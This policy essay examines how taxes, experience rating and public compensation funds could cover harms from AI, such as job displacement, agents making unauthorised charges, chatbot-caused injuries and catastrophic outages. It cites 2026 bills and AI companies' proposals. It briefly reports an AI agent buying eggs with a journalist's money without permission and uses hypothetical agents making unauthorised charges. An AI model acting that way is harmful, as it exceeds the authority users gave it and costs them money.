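In case B, users claim only a quarter of their losses. An untested agent costs the developer $10 million a year in refunds and costs users another $30 million that they never claim. A $30 million tax would make the developer pay the full $40 million. But if the tax stayed the same after testing, the developer still wouldn't test, because the tests would cost $20 million and save it only $8 million in refunds.

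Suppose the agent is worth $35 million a year. The developer would withdraw it because keeping it would cost the developer $40 million, although a tested agent would cost society only $28 million. A tax based on measured risk would prevent this, because it would fall to $6 million for a tested agent. The developer would then pay $20 million for tests, $2 million in refunds and $6 million in tax, and keep the remaining $7 million.

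Shavell suggests that taxes work well for air pollution, where lawsuits are unlikely and a ton of a pollutant does similar harm whoever emits it. Liability works better for oil spills and crane accidents, because the danger depends heavily on the particular firm and its precautions. In cases B and C, few victims of AI harms will sue successfully, as with air pollution, but one model may be far more dangerous than another, as with firms that might spill oil. A levy on revenue or tokens would therefore be a poor replacement for liability in those cases, though a reasonable supplement.

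A tax also has an advantage when a firm's assets are limited. In case D, the expected harm without the safety controls is $800 million a year. A developer with $5 billion could pay a tax of that amount for several years, but could not pay for the $40 billion loss all at once. However, the tax would lead the developer to adopt the controls only if adopting them reduced the tax.

### Charging each developer for its own claims

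The 3% levy in case A doesn't depend on how many workers each developer's model has displaced. Suppose one developer accounts for $450 million of the claims and the other for $150 million. Each still pays $300 million, so the second developer covers $150 million of claims that come from the first one's model. If the first developer reduced the claims from its model by $100 million, its bill wouldn't change.

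Experience rating sets a firm's contribution according to the claims it has given rise to. Under this system, the two developers would pay $450 million and $150 million, or 4.5% and 1.5% of their revenue. If the first developer reduced its claims by $100 million, it would save the full $100 million.

Somebody then has to decide whose model replaced each worker. A call centre might use one company's model to recognise speech and another's to answer questions, and might have cut some of the jobs anyway after losing a contract. This uncertainty is less serious than in a lawsuit, where it can leave a worker without compensation. The public scheme has already paid her, so a mistake only shifts money between two companies.

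That makes rough rules more acceptable. An agency could divide each employer's claims among developers according to what the employer spent on their models. If an employer spent $6 million on one developer's models and $2 million on another's, the first developer would be responsible for 75% of the claims. This would undercharge the developer of a cheap model that replaced many workers, but the agency would need only invoices to apply it.

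### Unemployment insurance and layoffs

The United States already uses experience rating for layoffs. Each state taxes employers to fund unemployment benefits and sets an employer's tax rate by its layoff history. Most states keep an account for each employer, add the taxes it has paid, subtract the benefits its former workers have drawn, and divide the balance by its payroll. Employers with a lower result pay a higher rate.

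Every state also has a maximum tax rate. An employer already paying it owes nothing more for its next layoff, and other employers cover the cost. The economist Robert Topel estimated in 1983 that this subsidy accounted for roughly 30% of unemployment from temporary layoffs, which suggests that employers respond to the cost of layoffs. But an employer that lays off a worker for two slow months saves only two months' wages, while a call centre that automates her job saves her wages every year. The same tax would probably have much less effect on the decision to automate.

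The system also works badly for a company that dismisses nearly everyone, because the company soon reaches the maximum rate and has little payroll left to tax. If it closes, the state can collect nothing more from it. A developer whose revenue grows as call centres shrink would be much easier to charge.

Washington State is a useful comparison because it charged all employers the same rate until the mid-1980s. Patricia Anderson and Bruce Meyer found in a 2000 study that, after the state introduced experience rating, fewer people claimed benefits and officials denied more of the claims. Some of the fall in claims may reflect steadier employment, but employers also had a new reason to argue that a worker had quit or been dismissed for misconduct. The total alone doesn't show how many workers kept their jobs and how many lost a benefit they deserved.

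### Workers' compensation and deaths at work

Workers' compensation provides better evidence on safety. It covers injuries at work without proof of fault, and employers generally fund it through insurance premiums. A small firm pays close to the average rate for its kind of work, because a year without accidents may just be luck. A large firm's premium depends much more on its own claims, usually over the previous three years, and some of the largest firms pay claims directly.

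Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi used differences in workers' compensation benefits between US states to study deaths at work. Higher benefits make an injury more expensive for an employer whose premiums reflect its claims, so they should encourage more care. In work published in 1989 and in their book *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks* (1990), they estimated that without workers' compensation the death rate would be about a fifth to a third higher. These figures are more trustworthy than counts of claims because an employer can hardly hide a death, though states with generous benefits may differ in other ways that affect safety.

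Data on less serious injuries are harder to interpret. Reported injuries often rise when benefits do, partly because workers are more likely to claim. John Ruser found in the 1980s that the rise was smaller in larger firms, whose premiums depend more on their own injury records. Those firms may have become safer, or they may have discouraged workers from reporting injuries.

Experience rating seems to lead firms both to put more effort into safety and to manage claims more aggressively. Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon found both effects in a 2002 study of firms in Quebec. In a 2012 review of the funding of Ontario's scheme, the law professor Harry Arthurs concluded that some employers had almost certainly been suppressing claims.

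AI developers would have similar temptations. A developer that paid for each displaced worker would want employers to blame layoffs on falling demand, and one that paid for each injury in case C would rather not keep chat logs linking its model to the injury. A government could reduce the problem by deciding on the worker's benefit first, without involving the developer, and by fining companies that conceal evidence. It could also charge developers for injuries that officials find in hospital records, even if the victims don't come forward.

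Experience rating would still be useless for a rare catastrophe. A developer could have a perfect record for decades before a disaster like case D. Any levy for that risk would have to depend on inspections and tests.

### Whether to discourage displacement

Experience rating makes sense for workplace deaths because nobody wants more of them. Displacement is different because the model in case A produces gains that exceed the workers' losses. Charging the developer the full $600 million through experience rating would have the same effect as making it liable for the workers' market loss, and could keep a worthwhile model off the market.

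A flat levy has almost no such effect. Suppose the two developers earn $200 million of their combined $20 billion from call-centre products. Those products account for $6 million of the $600 million levy, and the remaining $594 million comes from customers or owners of the developers' other products. The levy raises money well, but someone who pays for an AI tutor could fairly ask why she is compensating call-centre workers.

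Some economists do want to slow automation, but that would take a much higher charge. Suppose an employer replaces a worker who earns $40,000 a year with AI that costs 30% of her wage, or $12,000. A 3% levy adds $360 to that cost if the developer passes it on in full. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, the tax that prevents excessive automation is 30% of the wage. Here, that would add $12,000 and double the cost of the AI.

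Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, suggests a 10% surcharge on what customers pay for AI tokens. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, he reasons that this would roughly match the 10% that employers pay in payroll taxes and so reduce the incentive to replace people. But the surcharge would be smaller than the payroll taxes when the AI costs less than the worker it replaces. For example, if AI costing $12,000 a year replaced a worker earning $40,000, the surcharge would be $1,200, while the payroll taxes would have been $4,000.

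The best argument for discouraging displacement is that employers can carry it out in ways that do less harm. Suppose three months' notice would reduce each worker's loss from $30,000 to $20,000, because she could look for another job while still being paid. Only her employer can give that notice. An experience-rated charge on employers would reward them for giving it, while a flat levy on developers could pay for most of the benefits. In cases B and C it makes more sense to charge developers by their record, since they can make the model safer.

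### Bills in Congress

None of the 2026 proposals to tax AI for the benefit of workers has become law, and they differ widely in what they would do for someone in case A.

Kelly introduced his bill in September with no co-sponsors. It would create an AI Horizon Fund, financed by three taxes on the largest technology companies: one on digital advertising revenue, one on AI use (measured by the data generated), and one on AI firms' "excess profits". Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports that the fund would start with $30 billion from the treasury, which it would repay over time. Benefits could therefore begin before the taxes raised much money.

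Besides training and job programmes, the bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks. A call-centre worker who earned $40,000 a year and used the full 26 weeks would receive $15,000, half of her loss.

The supporters quoted in Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) mostly argue that companies that profit from AI, or cause the disruption, should pay for it. Those arguments are weak grounds for claiming that companies owe a debt to each worker, because losses caused by market changes usually don't wrong anyone. They are more persuasive as reasons for choosing one tax over another.

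Representative Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which the House referred to two committees in August, would tax companies that develop or sell access to large AI models. According to PRIA's summary of the bill (PRIA is a service that tracks legislation), a company would owe 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain related transactions, whichever is higher. These rates would apply when unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, is 5% or less, and would rise with unemployment above that level.

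In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar said that using two measures would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. Using both would also extend the tax to AI that companies give away. A developer with $10 billion of AI revenue would normally owe $300 million, but would owe $400 million if it processed $20 billion worth of tokens, including free ones.

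The money would fund grants to create jobs in areas such as child care, housing and infrastructure, with up to 20% for training. Casar rejects a small universal income as "dystopic" and compares relying on job training alone to offering swimming lessons on the Titanic. A displaced call-centre worker might get one of the new jobs, but the bill wouldn't replace the wages she had lost. Case A alone wouldn't raise national unemployment enough to change the tax rate.

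Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go much further, imposing a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with over $200 million in annual sales. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* summary says the resulting public fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, partly as direct payments to all Americans. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, has proposed an "AI dividend" that would also share AI's gains directly with the public. As with Marinescu's Digital Dividend, most of these payments would go to people who had not lost their jobs.

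Senator Ron Wyden has proposed taxing the gross receipts of companies that operate US data centres and prioritising people harmed by AI when spending the revenue. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, notes that Wyden published the proposal in August as a draft for comment, not as a bill.

### What AI companies have proposed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports him saying that the government could have the money "redistributed in some way" and that the tax was not in his economic interest. In June 2026 he also proposed taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains to pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026)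 adds that he wanted incentives for employers to keep staff.

Anthropic's own plan is more cautious than its chief executive's remarks. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes three levels of disruption, with unemployment at 5%, at 10% and at an unprecedented level. The plan makes expanded unemployment insurance the priority at 10%, and calls for new sources of tax revenue only at the third level. Even then, a levy on AI use is just one option. Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment* quotes a list that also includes higher capital gains taxes and taxes on consumption, and reports that Anthropic isn't ready to advocate any of them. Under this plan, all the workers in case A could lose their jobs without making a new tax more likely.

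Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that OpenAI's proposals, published in April, suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, or new taxes related to automated labour. A higher corporate income tax would cost OpenAI little at present because, as Ramzanali notes, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A capital gains tax would fall on investors, and a tax on automated labour might fall on employers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in talks with Sanders and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies.

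The companies have obvious reasons to make such proposals. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a promise to help workers may reassure voters and make harsher laws less likely. A tax that starts only after mass unemployment also costs the companies nothing now. Still, a company can sincerely support a tax that it would never pay voluntarily, because giving up 3% of its revenue alone would put it at a disadvantage, while a law would charge its rivals too. But when Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the proposed taxes, neither answered.

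### Innovation, prices and relocation

A levy on revenue is harder on a young company than a tax on profits. If a developer makes $1 billion of profit on $10 billion of revenue, a 3% levy takes 30% of the profit. If it makes a loss on the same revenue, it still owes $300 million and must borrow the money or raise it from investors. Ostertag (2026) argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that a tax on computing power would slow productivity growth and do little to protect workers.

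Gordon and Patel make the related point that a tax can't both sharply reduce AI use and raise a lot of money. They would rather tax income from capital more heavily throughout the economy, since most of AI's gains are likely to go to capital. A tax on windfall profits wouldn't discourage AI use either, but they warn that it might take years to raise much money.

That delay is the main argument for taxing revenue. Workers need help when they lose their jobs, which may be long before the developer makes a profit. Casar replies that revenue from a tax on AI would grow along with the unemployment AI causes, whereas corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. A government could reduce the harm to young companies by exempting the first few hundred million dollars of revenue. Gordon and Patel are probably right that broader taxes on capital would be a better way to pay for support during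 mass unemployment, but a low levy would be enough for losses on the scale of case A.

Developers will also pass some of the levy on to customers. At 3%, a $20 monthly subscription would cost up to 60 cents more. It is reasonable for employers and their customers to bear part of the cost, because they receive $750 million of the $900 million gain in case A. A tax meant to slow automation also works only if employers notice it in the price. The charge is harder to justify for customers who have nothing to do with displacement, such as the hospital whose nurses use AI.

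Anderson and Meyer found that employers passed most of an industry's average unemployment tax on to workers through lower pay, but could pass on much less of the difference between their own rate and the average. The same would probably be true of developers' prices. If every developer paid a 3% levy, they could all pass it on to customers, but a developer charged 4.5% while its rival paid 1.5% would have to absorb much of the difference or lose customers. Experience rating is therefore more likely than a flat levy to make a careless developer bear the cost itself.

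A serious objection to taxing data centres or computing power is that developers can train their models abroad. Leddy quotes Tax Foundation analysts who make this criticism of Wyden's plan to end tax breaks for US data centres. A tax on sales to domestic customers is harder to avoid. Since 2020 Britain has charged large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces 2% of the revenue they earn from British users, wherever the companies are based. The US government has threatened tariffs over such taxes, so a small country might hesitate to impose one on American AI developers.

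International agreement would help but looks unlikely for now. In June a US Treasury official said AI didn't belong in international talks on taxing the digital economy, because defining the problem would be too hard, according to Bloomberg Tax's *AI Has No Place in Global Digital Tax Talks, US Official Says* (2026).

Models that anyone can download are even harder to tax, since a call centre can run one on its own computers without buying anything from the developer. Under Casar's bill, the company that deploys such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs (Representative Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). This would close that gap, but tax officials would then have to determine why a company had cut staff, which a flat levy was supposed to avoid.

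## Public funds that pay first and recover the money later

A levy on developers can pay for a compensation fund, but the law also has to specify whether victims may still sue and whether the developer responsible for an injury must repay the fund. A no-fault fund, such as New Zealand's national accident scheme, pays for a defined class of injury without proof of fault, and it usually replaces or restricts lawsuits. A pay-first fund compensates the victim, then seeks to recover the money from the responsible firm, which remains liable. It does this through a recovery claim, the right of whoever has paid a victim to collect the money from the party responsible.

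Pay-first funds and no-fault funds are easy to confuse because the victim's experience is similar. Under both, she applies to a public office and doesn't have to prove carelessness. But the developer responsible can owe far more under a pay-first fund. Suppose a fund refunds the $80 million in case B. If ten developers finance a no-fault fund equally, the one with the faulty agent contributes $8 million, whereas a pay-first fund would bill it for the whole $80 million.

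### The vaccine injury programme

In the 1980s Congress worried that lawsuits against vaccine makers would lead to shortages. In 1986 it created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, a no-fault fund that now covers 16 vaccines. A tax of $0.75 on each dose finances the awards. Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes the procedure:

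1. The injured person files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims. The opposing party is the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer.
2. The department's medical staff review her records, and government lawyers say whether they contest the claim.
3. One of eight special masters, who work much like judges, decides whether she qualifies.
4. If she does, the special master awards medical costs, lost earnings and damages for pain and suffering. For a death, the estate receives $250,000.
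5. She can accept the money and give up her right to sue the manufacturer, or reject it and sue.

The petitioner still has to connect her injury to the vaccine, but the programme's table of injuries makes this easier. If her injury is on the table and began within the listed time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For an injury that isn't on the table, she needs a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

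About half of the petitions decided between the programme's start and August 1, 2026 ended in compensation (13,310 of 26,670), according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal agency that helps run the programme. About a third of the dismissals came in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, after special masters had rejected test cases claiming that vaccines cause autism. Of the petitions filed between 2006 and 2024 and since decided, 74% succeeded. About 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government hasn't concluded that the vaccine was responsible, so the number of successful petitions isn't a count of people injured by vaccines.

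The programme is much slower than Congress intended. Special masters are supposed to decide petitions within 240 days, but HRSA says the average is two to three years. Annual filings rose by 62% between 2015 and 2025, while the number of special masters stayed at eight. More than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2025.

The delay also weakens the limit on lawsuits, because a petitioner who has waited 240 days can withdraw and sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes a lawyer who filed and withdrew about 320 petitions so that clients could sue Merck over its Gardasil vaccine. A fund meant to replace lawsuits needs enough staff to decide claims on time, or it becomes an extra step before court.

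Control of the table is another weak point. The government added shoulder injuries from vaccination to the table in 2017, issued a rule removing them in January 2021, and later withdrew that rule. A table of AI injuries would need frequent updates as models changed, so developers and victims would both have reason to lobby whoever wrote it.

The tax is flat, so it doesn't reward a manufacturer for making its vaccine safer. This is tolerable for vaccines because regulators test and monitor them, but an AI developer that paid a similar tax and was protected from lawsuits would have much less reason to be careful.

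A no-fault fund can also pay almost nobody. Claims over COVID-19 vaccines go to a separate federal programme, which requires stronger evidence, allows only a year to apply and doesn't cover lawyers' fees. The law also makes it very hard to sue the manufacturers. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) reports that by June 2026 officials had decided 8,004 claims, found 149 eligible and paid 90, about 1% of those decided. Neither programme requires proof of fault, so the difference comes from their other conditions.

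### The oil spill fund

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which lets victims claim compensation from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund if the polluter doesn't pay what it owes.

A fisherman who loses his catch, for example, must first send his claim to the company responsible. If it denies liability or hasn't settled within 90 days, he can either sue it or apply to the fund, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)* explains for clean-up costs. If nobody knows where the oil came from, he can apply to the fund directly.

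He doesn't need a lawyer, but he has to document his loss, and he generally has three years to file a claim from when he could reasonably have discovered it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Spill Claims Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* lists the losses the fund covers, including clean-up costs, property damage and lost profits. People can claim lost income even if they don't own the damaged property, so the fund covers some of the purely economic losses that courts usually refuse to compensate. It doesn't cover personal injury.

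The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund has drawn its money mainly from a tax on oil, most recently 9 cents a barrel. The fund held $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal year 2024, and its yearly interest exceeded its recent spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). The tax was due to expire at the end of 2025, and Congress recessed that December without extending it, according to NEFI, a fuel trade association.

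The fund can spend at most $1.5 billion on one spill, including up to $750 million for damage to natural resources. The polluter's liability is usually capped too, and a polluter that spends more than its cap can ask the fund for the difference. The 2010 BP spill cost about $67 billion, which BP and the other companies responsible paid directly. If they had been unable to pay, the fund's maximum of $1.5 billion would have covered about 2% of the bill.

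The fund recovers little of what it spends. In fiscal years 2011 to 2013, excluding the BP spill, it paid out over $360 million, billed polluters for $272 million and collected $39 million, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. That is about 11% of what it paid out, though more might have arrived later. The fund couldn't bill anyone for many large payments because the polluter had reached its liability limit, officials couldn't establish every element of liability, or nobody could identify the source.

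This doesn't mean that polluters bear only 11% of the cost of spills. The fund mostly receives claims polluters haven't paid, which are the hardest to collect. In an earlier study of 51 spills that each cost over $1 million, GAO estimated that the responsible companies paid 72% to 78% of the total. The threat of a government bill may encourage a solvent company to settle with victims itself, so the amount the fund collects is a poor measure of its effect on safety.

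### The black lung fund's debt

Since 1978, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund has paid benefits to coal miners disabled by lung disease from their work, and to their surviving dependants. The miner's former employer is supposed to pay if officials can identify it. The fund pays when they can't or when the employer is insolvent. It can also pay while an employer contests a claim, and then demand reimbursement from the employer.

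The fund is financed by a tax on coal, currently up to $1.10 a ton from underground mines and $0.55 from surface mines. The tax fell short almost from the start, so the fund borrowed from the US Treasury, and interest added to the debt. In 2008 Congress used general revenue to write off about $6.5 billion of it, but the fund soon had to borrow again.

Coal production has fallen by more than half since 2008, while miners who breathed the dust decades ago still need benefits. Some employers also failed to set aside enough money. Between 2014 and 2016, three bankrupt coal companies left the fund responsible for an estimated $865 million in future benefits. The government had required them to post only about $27 million in security.

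Miners kept receiving their benefits because the fund could borrow, but taxpayers bore costs that Congress had meant the coal industry to bear. An AI fund could have the same problem if it taxed something that shrank, such as the price of tokens, while people with old injuries still needed treatment. The law should require officials to raise the levy when claims exceed revenue, and should make developers post security while they still have money.

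### How much money reaches victims

Asbestos litigation is a useful comparison because it involved hundreds of thousands of people, many defendants and diseases that took decades to appear. Stephen Carroll and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, estimated in *Asbestos Litigation* (2005) that defendants and insurers had spent $70 billion by the end of 2002. Of that, 42% went to claimants, 27% to their lawyers and other legal costs, and 31% to the defendants' legal costs. A RAND study from the 1980s had put the claimants' share at 37%.

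The vaccine fund has done much better over its lifetime. Injured people and their families have received about 89% of the $5.67 billion it has paid in awards and petitioners' legal costs. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the vaccine figure omits the cost of the government's lawyers, medical reviewers and special masters, whereas the asbestos figure includes the cost of the defendants' lawyers.

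The vaccine fund's advantage is also shrinking. In fiscal year 2025, petitioners received $143 million and lawyers $64 million, so petitioners got 69% of the total. If the government's side cost another $50 million, for example, their share would fall to 56%. One reason for the decline is that awards have become smaller, and a small claim can need almost as much legal work as a large one. Awards averaged over $1 million in 2010 but about $138,000 in 2025, partly because adults with flu vaccine injuries now bring most of the petitions.

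In case B, even $20 of paperwork would equal half the value of a claim, so a fund would help the users only if it paid them almost automatically.

A fund that costs little to run can still compensate people badly. Many asbestos companies went bankrupt and left their remaining money in trusts, which pay claims according to a schedule without a trial. Another RAND study found in 2010 that the median trust paid only 25% of the value it assigned to a claim. The trusts spent relatively little on lawyers, but they didn't have enough money for everyone who was ill.

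### The stick, the carrot and the net

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three responses to harm from AI agents: tort liability (the stick), protection from liability for developers that accept audits or disclose more about their models (the carrot), and no-fault compensation (the net).

One of the examples closely resembles case B. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards against unauthorised purchases. The journalist had logged the agent into his grocery account, which could matter in court. In four US states and the District of Columbia, a victim who is even 1% to blame for an accident can lose a negligence claim entirely. In 33 other states, a victim loses the claim if his share of the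 blame reaches about half. Haykel worries that developers will use these rules to blame their users. A no-fault fund would avoid that dispute.

The law could reward audited developers while preserving some redress. It might cap the damages they owe, or protect them only from claims by customers who had agreed to use their products, so that strangers could still sue. The second option would help some victims in case D but leave the users in case B without a claim, so it would work best alongside a fund for customers.

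The first of Haykel's three main worries about no-fault compensation is missing data. Car insurers have records of millions of crashes, but nobody has similar records for AI agents, whose failures range from wrong purchases to business disruption. Without them, a fund could underestimate losses and run out of money, or overestimate them and overcharge developers. Haykel recommends a federal incident-reporting system and small trials in areas such as financial services. A trial might cover unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount. However, a minimum of $50 would exclude all 2 million users in case B, who are least able to recover their money any other way.

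Voluntary membership is also a problem, because careful developers may leave. Suppose two developers split the $11 million bill in case C equally, although the careful one caused only $1.1 million of it. The careful developer would save $4.4 million by leaving and paying only for the injuries it caused, and the fund would then have to charge its rival the other $9.9 million or cut benefits. Compulsory membership would prevent this, and experience rating would stop the careful developer from subsidising its rival.

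The third worry is moral hazard, since developers may neglect safety if a shared fund pays for their mistakes. Haykel suggests combining a fund with liability, citing the oil spill fund as a model because it pays when the polluter doesn't and then tries to recover the money. This is the most promising idea in the report, but the oil fund's record suggests that the right to recover money isn't enough unless officials can also prove the claim and find a firm that can pay it.

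### A pay-first fund for small charges

In case B, a user would need to show only that the agent had charged her without permission. A bank statement and the agent's activity log would usually be enough. It would be better still for the fund to order the developer to identify everyone affected and credit their accounts directly, because if the fund waited for applications, most users would probably get nothing, as in many class-action settlements.

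American banks already do something similar with disputed electronic payments. If a bank needs more than ten business days to investigate, it generally has to return the money provisionally. But a customer who gives someone access to her account has usually authorised what that person does with it, and a bank could argue that the same is true of an AI agent. So the fund would need its own definition of an unauthorised charge.

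The developer could have 30 days to refund the users itself. If it didn't, the fund would pay them and bill the developer for the $80 million plus the fund's costs. This would combine two million claims, each too small to take to court, into one that is well worth bringing.

The law would have to give the fund stronger rights than the users have, because someone who takes over a victim's claim normally takes over its weaknesses too. If the users had agreed to individual arbitration or couldn't sue for purely financial loss, the fund might recover nothing. Congress could avoid this by making the developer directly and strictly liable to the fund. The developer could then try to recover its payments from the shops that kept the users' money, or from another firm that caused the fault.

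As under strict liability without a fund, the developer would test its agent only if it expected to pay more than 62.5% of the losses, either in refunds or to the fund. It would test if it expected to pay 72%, the lower of the figures for large oil spills, but not if it expected to pay 11%. Users would get their refunds either way, and the levy or taxpayers would cover whatever the fund couldn't collect.

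### Using an injury table in case C

A table of injuries could help the patients in case C, who can't prove that the chatbot caused their injuries. The table might require a medical record of the listed injury and a chat log showing that the patient had asked about her condition shortly beforehand. If 180 of the 1,100 patients met this test, including all 100 whom the chatbot had injured, the fund would pay those 180 in full. Other rules would be cheaper or more generous:

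| Whom the fund pays | Total paid | Developer's share | Left for others to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,100 patients, in full | $121 million | $11 million | $110 million |
| The 180 with a relevant chat log, in full | $19.8 million | $11 million | $8.8 million |
| All 1,100 patients, 9.1% of their loss | $11 million | $11 million | $0 |

The developer's share is the same in every row because the chatbot caused $11 million of harm. To recover that share, the fund would have to show that the chatbot had added 100 injuries, but not which ones, since it would already have paid the injured people. The law would need to accept statistics as proof, as Florida's did for tobacco.

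The second rule seems the best compromise. All 100 people receive their full $110,000 each, and a levy on all chatbot developers could cover the remaining $8.8 million. That is 80 cents for each of the chatbot's 11 million users, close to the vaccine tax on a single dose. The first rule treats everyone with the injury alike, but most of its cost has nothing to do with AI, so it would be fairer to fund it through general taxation.

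The rule depends on chat logs. If the developer had deleted them, officials could presume that the logs supported the patient's claim and charge the developer for the payment, much as Porat and Stein propose for lawsuits.

The developer would owe the fund nothing if the chatbot caused too few extra injuries to distinguish from chance. The fund would still pay patients who met the conditions in the table, but the developer would have no financial reason to prevent the extra injuries. Regulators would have to look for the fault in other ways, such as testing the chatbot's advice.

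### When the fund can't recover a catastrophe

In case D, a hospital would show records of the outage and its extra costs, while a shop might show its usual sales and its sales that week. Injured patients would need medical evidence, though the fund could presume that the outage caused an injury if the patient had missed urgent treatment. The oil fund's 90-day wait would be too long for a hospital that had to pay its staff, so the fund should make emergency payments within days and check the details afterwards.

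The fund would also have to be very large. If it had the oil fund's cap of $1.5 billion per incident, it could cover less than 4% of the $40 billion loss. Even the oil fund's entire $9.6 billion would cover only 24%, so the government would need to lend the fund most of the money.

The fund couldn't collect more than the developer's $5 billion, however good its recovery claim. Lawmakers would have to decide who gets that money first. Suppose the fund paid half of every loss, or $20 billion, and victims claimed the other $20 billion from the developer. If the fund and the victims shared the developer's assets equally, victims would end up with $22.5 billion in total. If victims came first, they would have $25 billion. Victims should come first because the fund, unlike them, can raise more money.

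If the fund paid every loss in full, someone would have to cover the $35 billion it couldn't recover. Five surviving developers could repay it over ten years through a levy of $700 million each per year, before interest, but some of them might fail, as the coal companies did. The Price-Anderson Act has less of this risk because many more contributors share the cost. Taxpayers would probably have to guarantee at least part of the debt.

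Recovering the money after the disaster also wouldn't make the developer adopt the safety controls. As with a government guarantee, the fund would have to charge the developer a fee in advance and lower it if the developer adopted the controls, or regulators would have to require them.

### Why case A fits badly

A pay-first fund needs someone to recover the money from, and in case A nobody has wronged the call-centre workers. The fund could pay them $600 million, but it would have no claim against the developer or the employers. Congress could create a claim by making the developer liable for lost wages, but that liability might keep a worthwhile model off the market.

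A no-fault fund fits case A somewhat better, because it can pay people even when no one has done anything wrong. But officials would still have to decide which layoffs AI had caused, and the fund would then be much the same as adjustment assistance financed by a levy.

A public fund that pays first can help when an employer already owes workers money. In Britain, if an insolvent employer can't pay the redundancy money that the law requires, the government pays the workers and takes over their claims against the employer. A similar arrangement could protect a call-centre worker whose employer automated her job and then went bankrupt, but it would cover only the severance pay she was legally owed, not the rest of her $30,000 loss.
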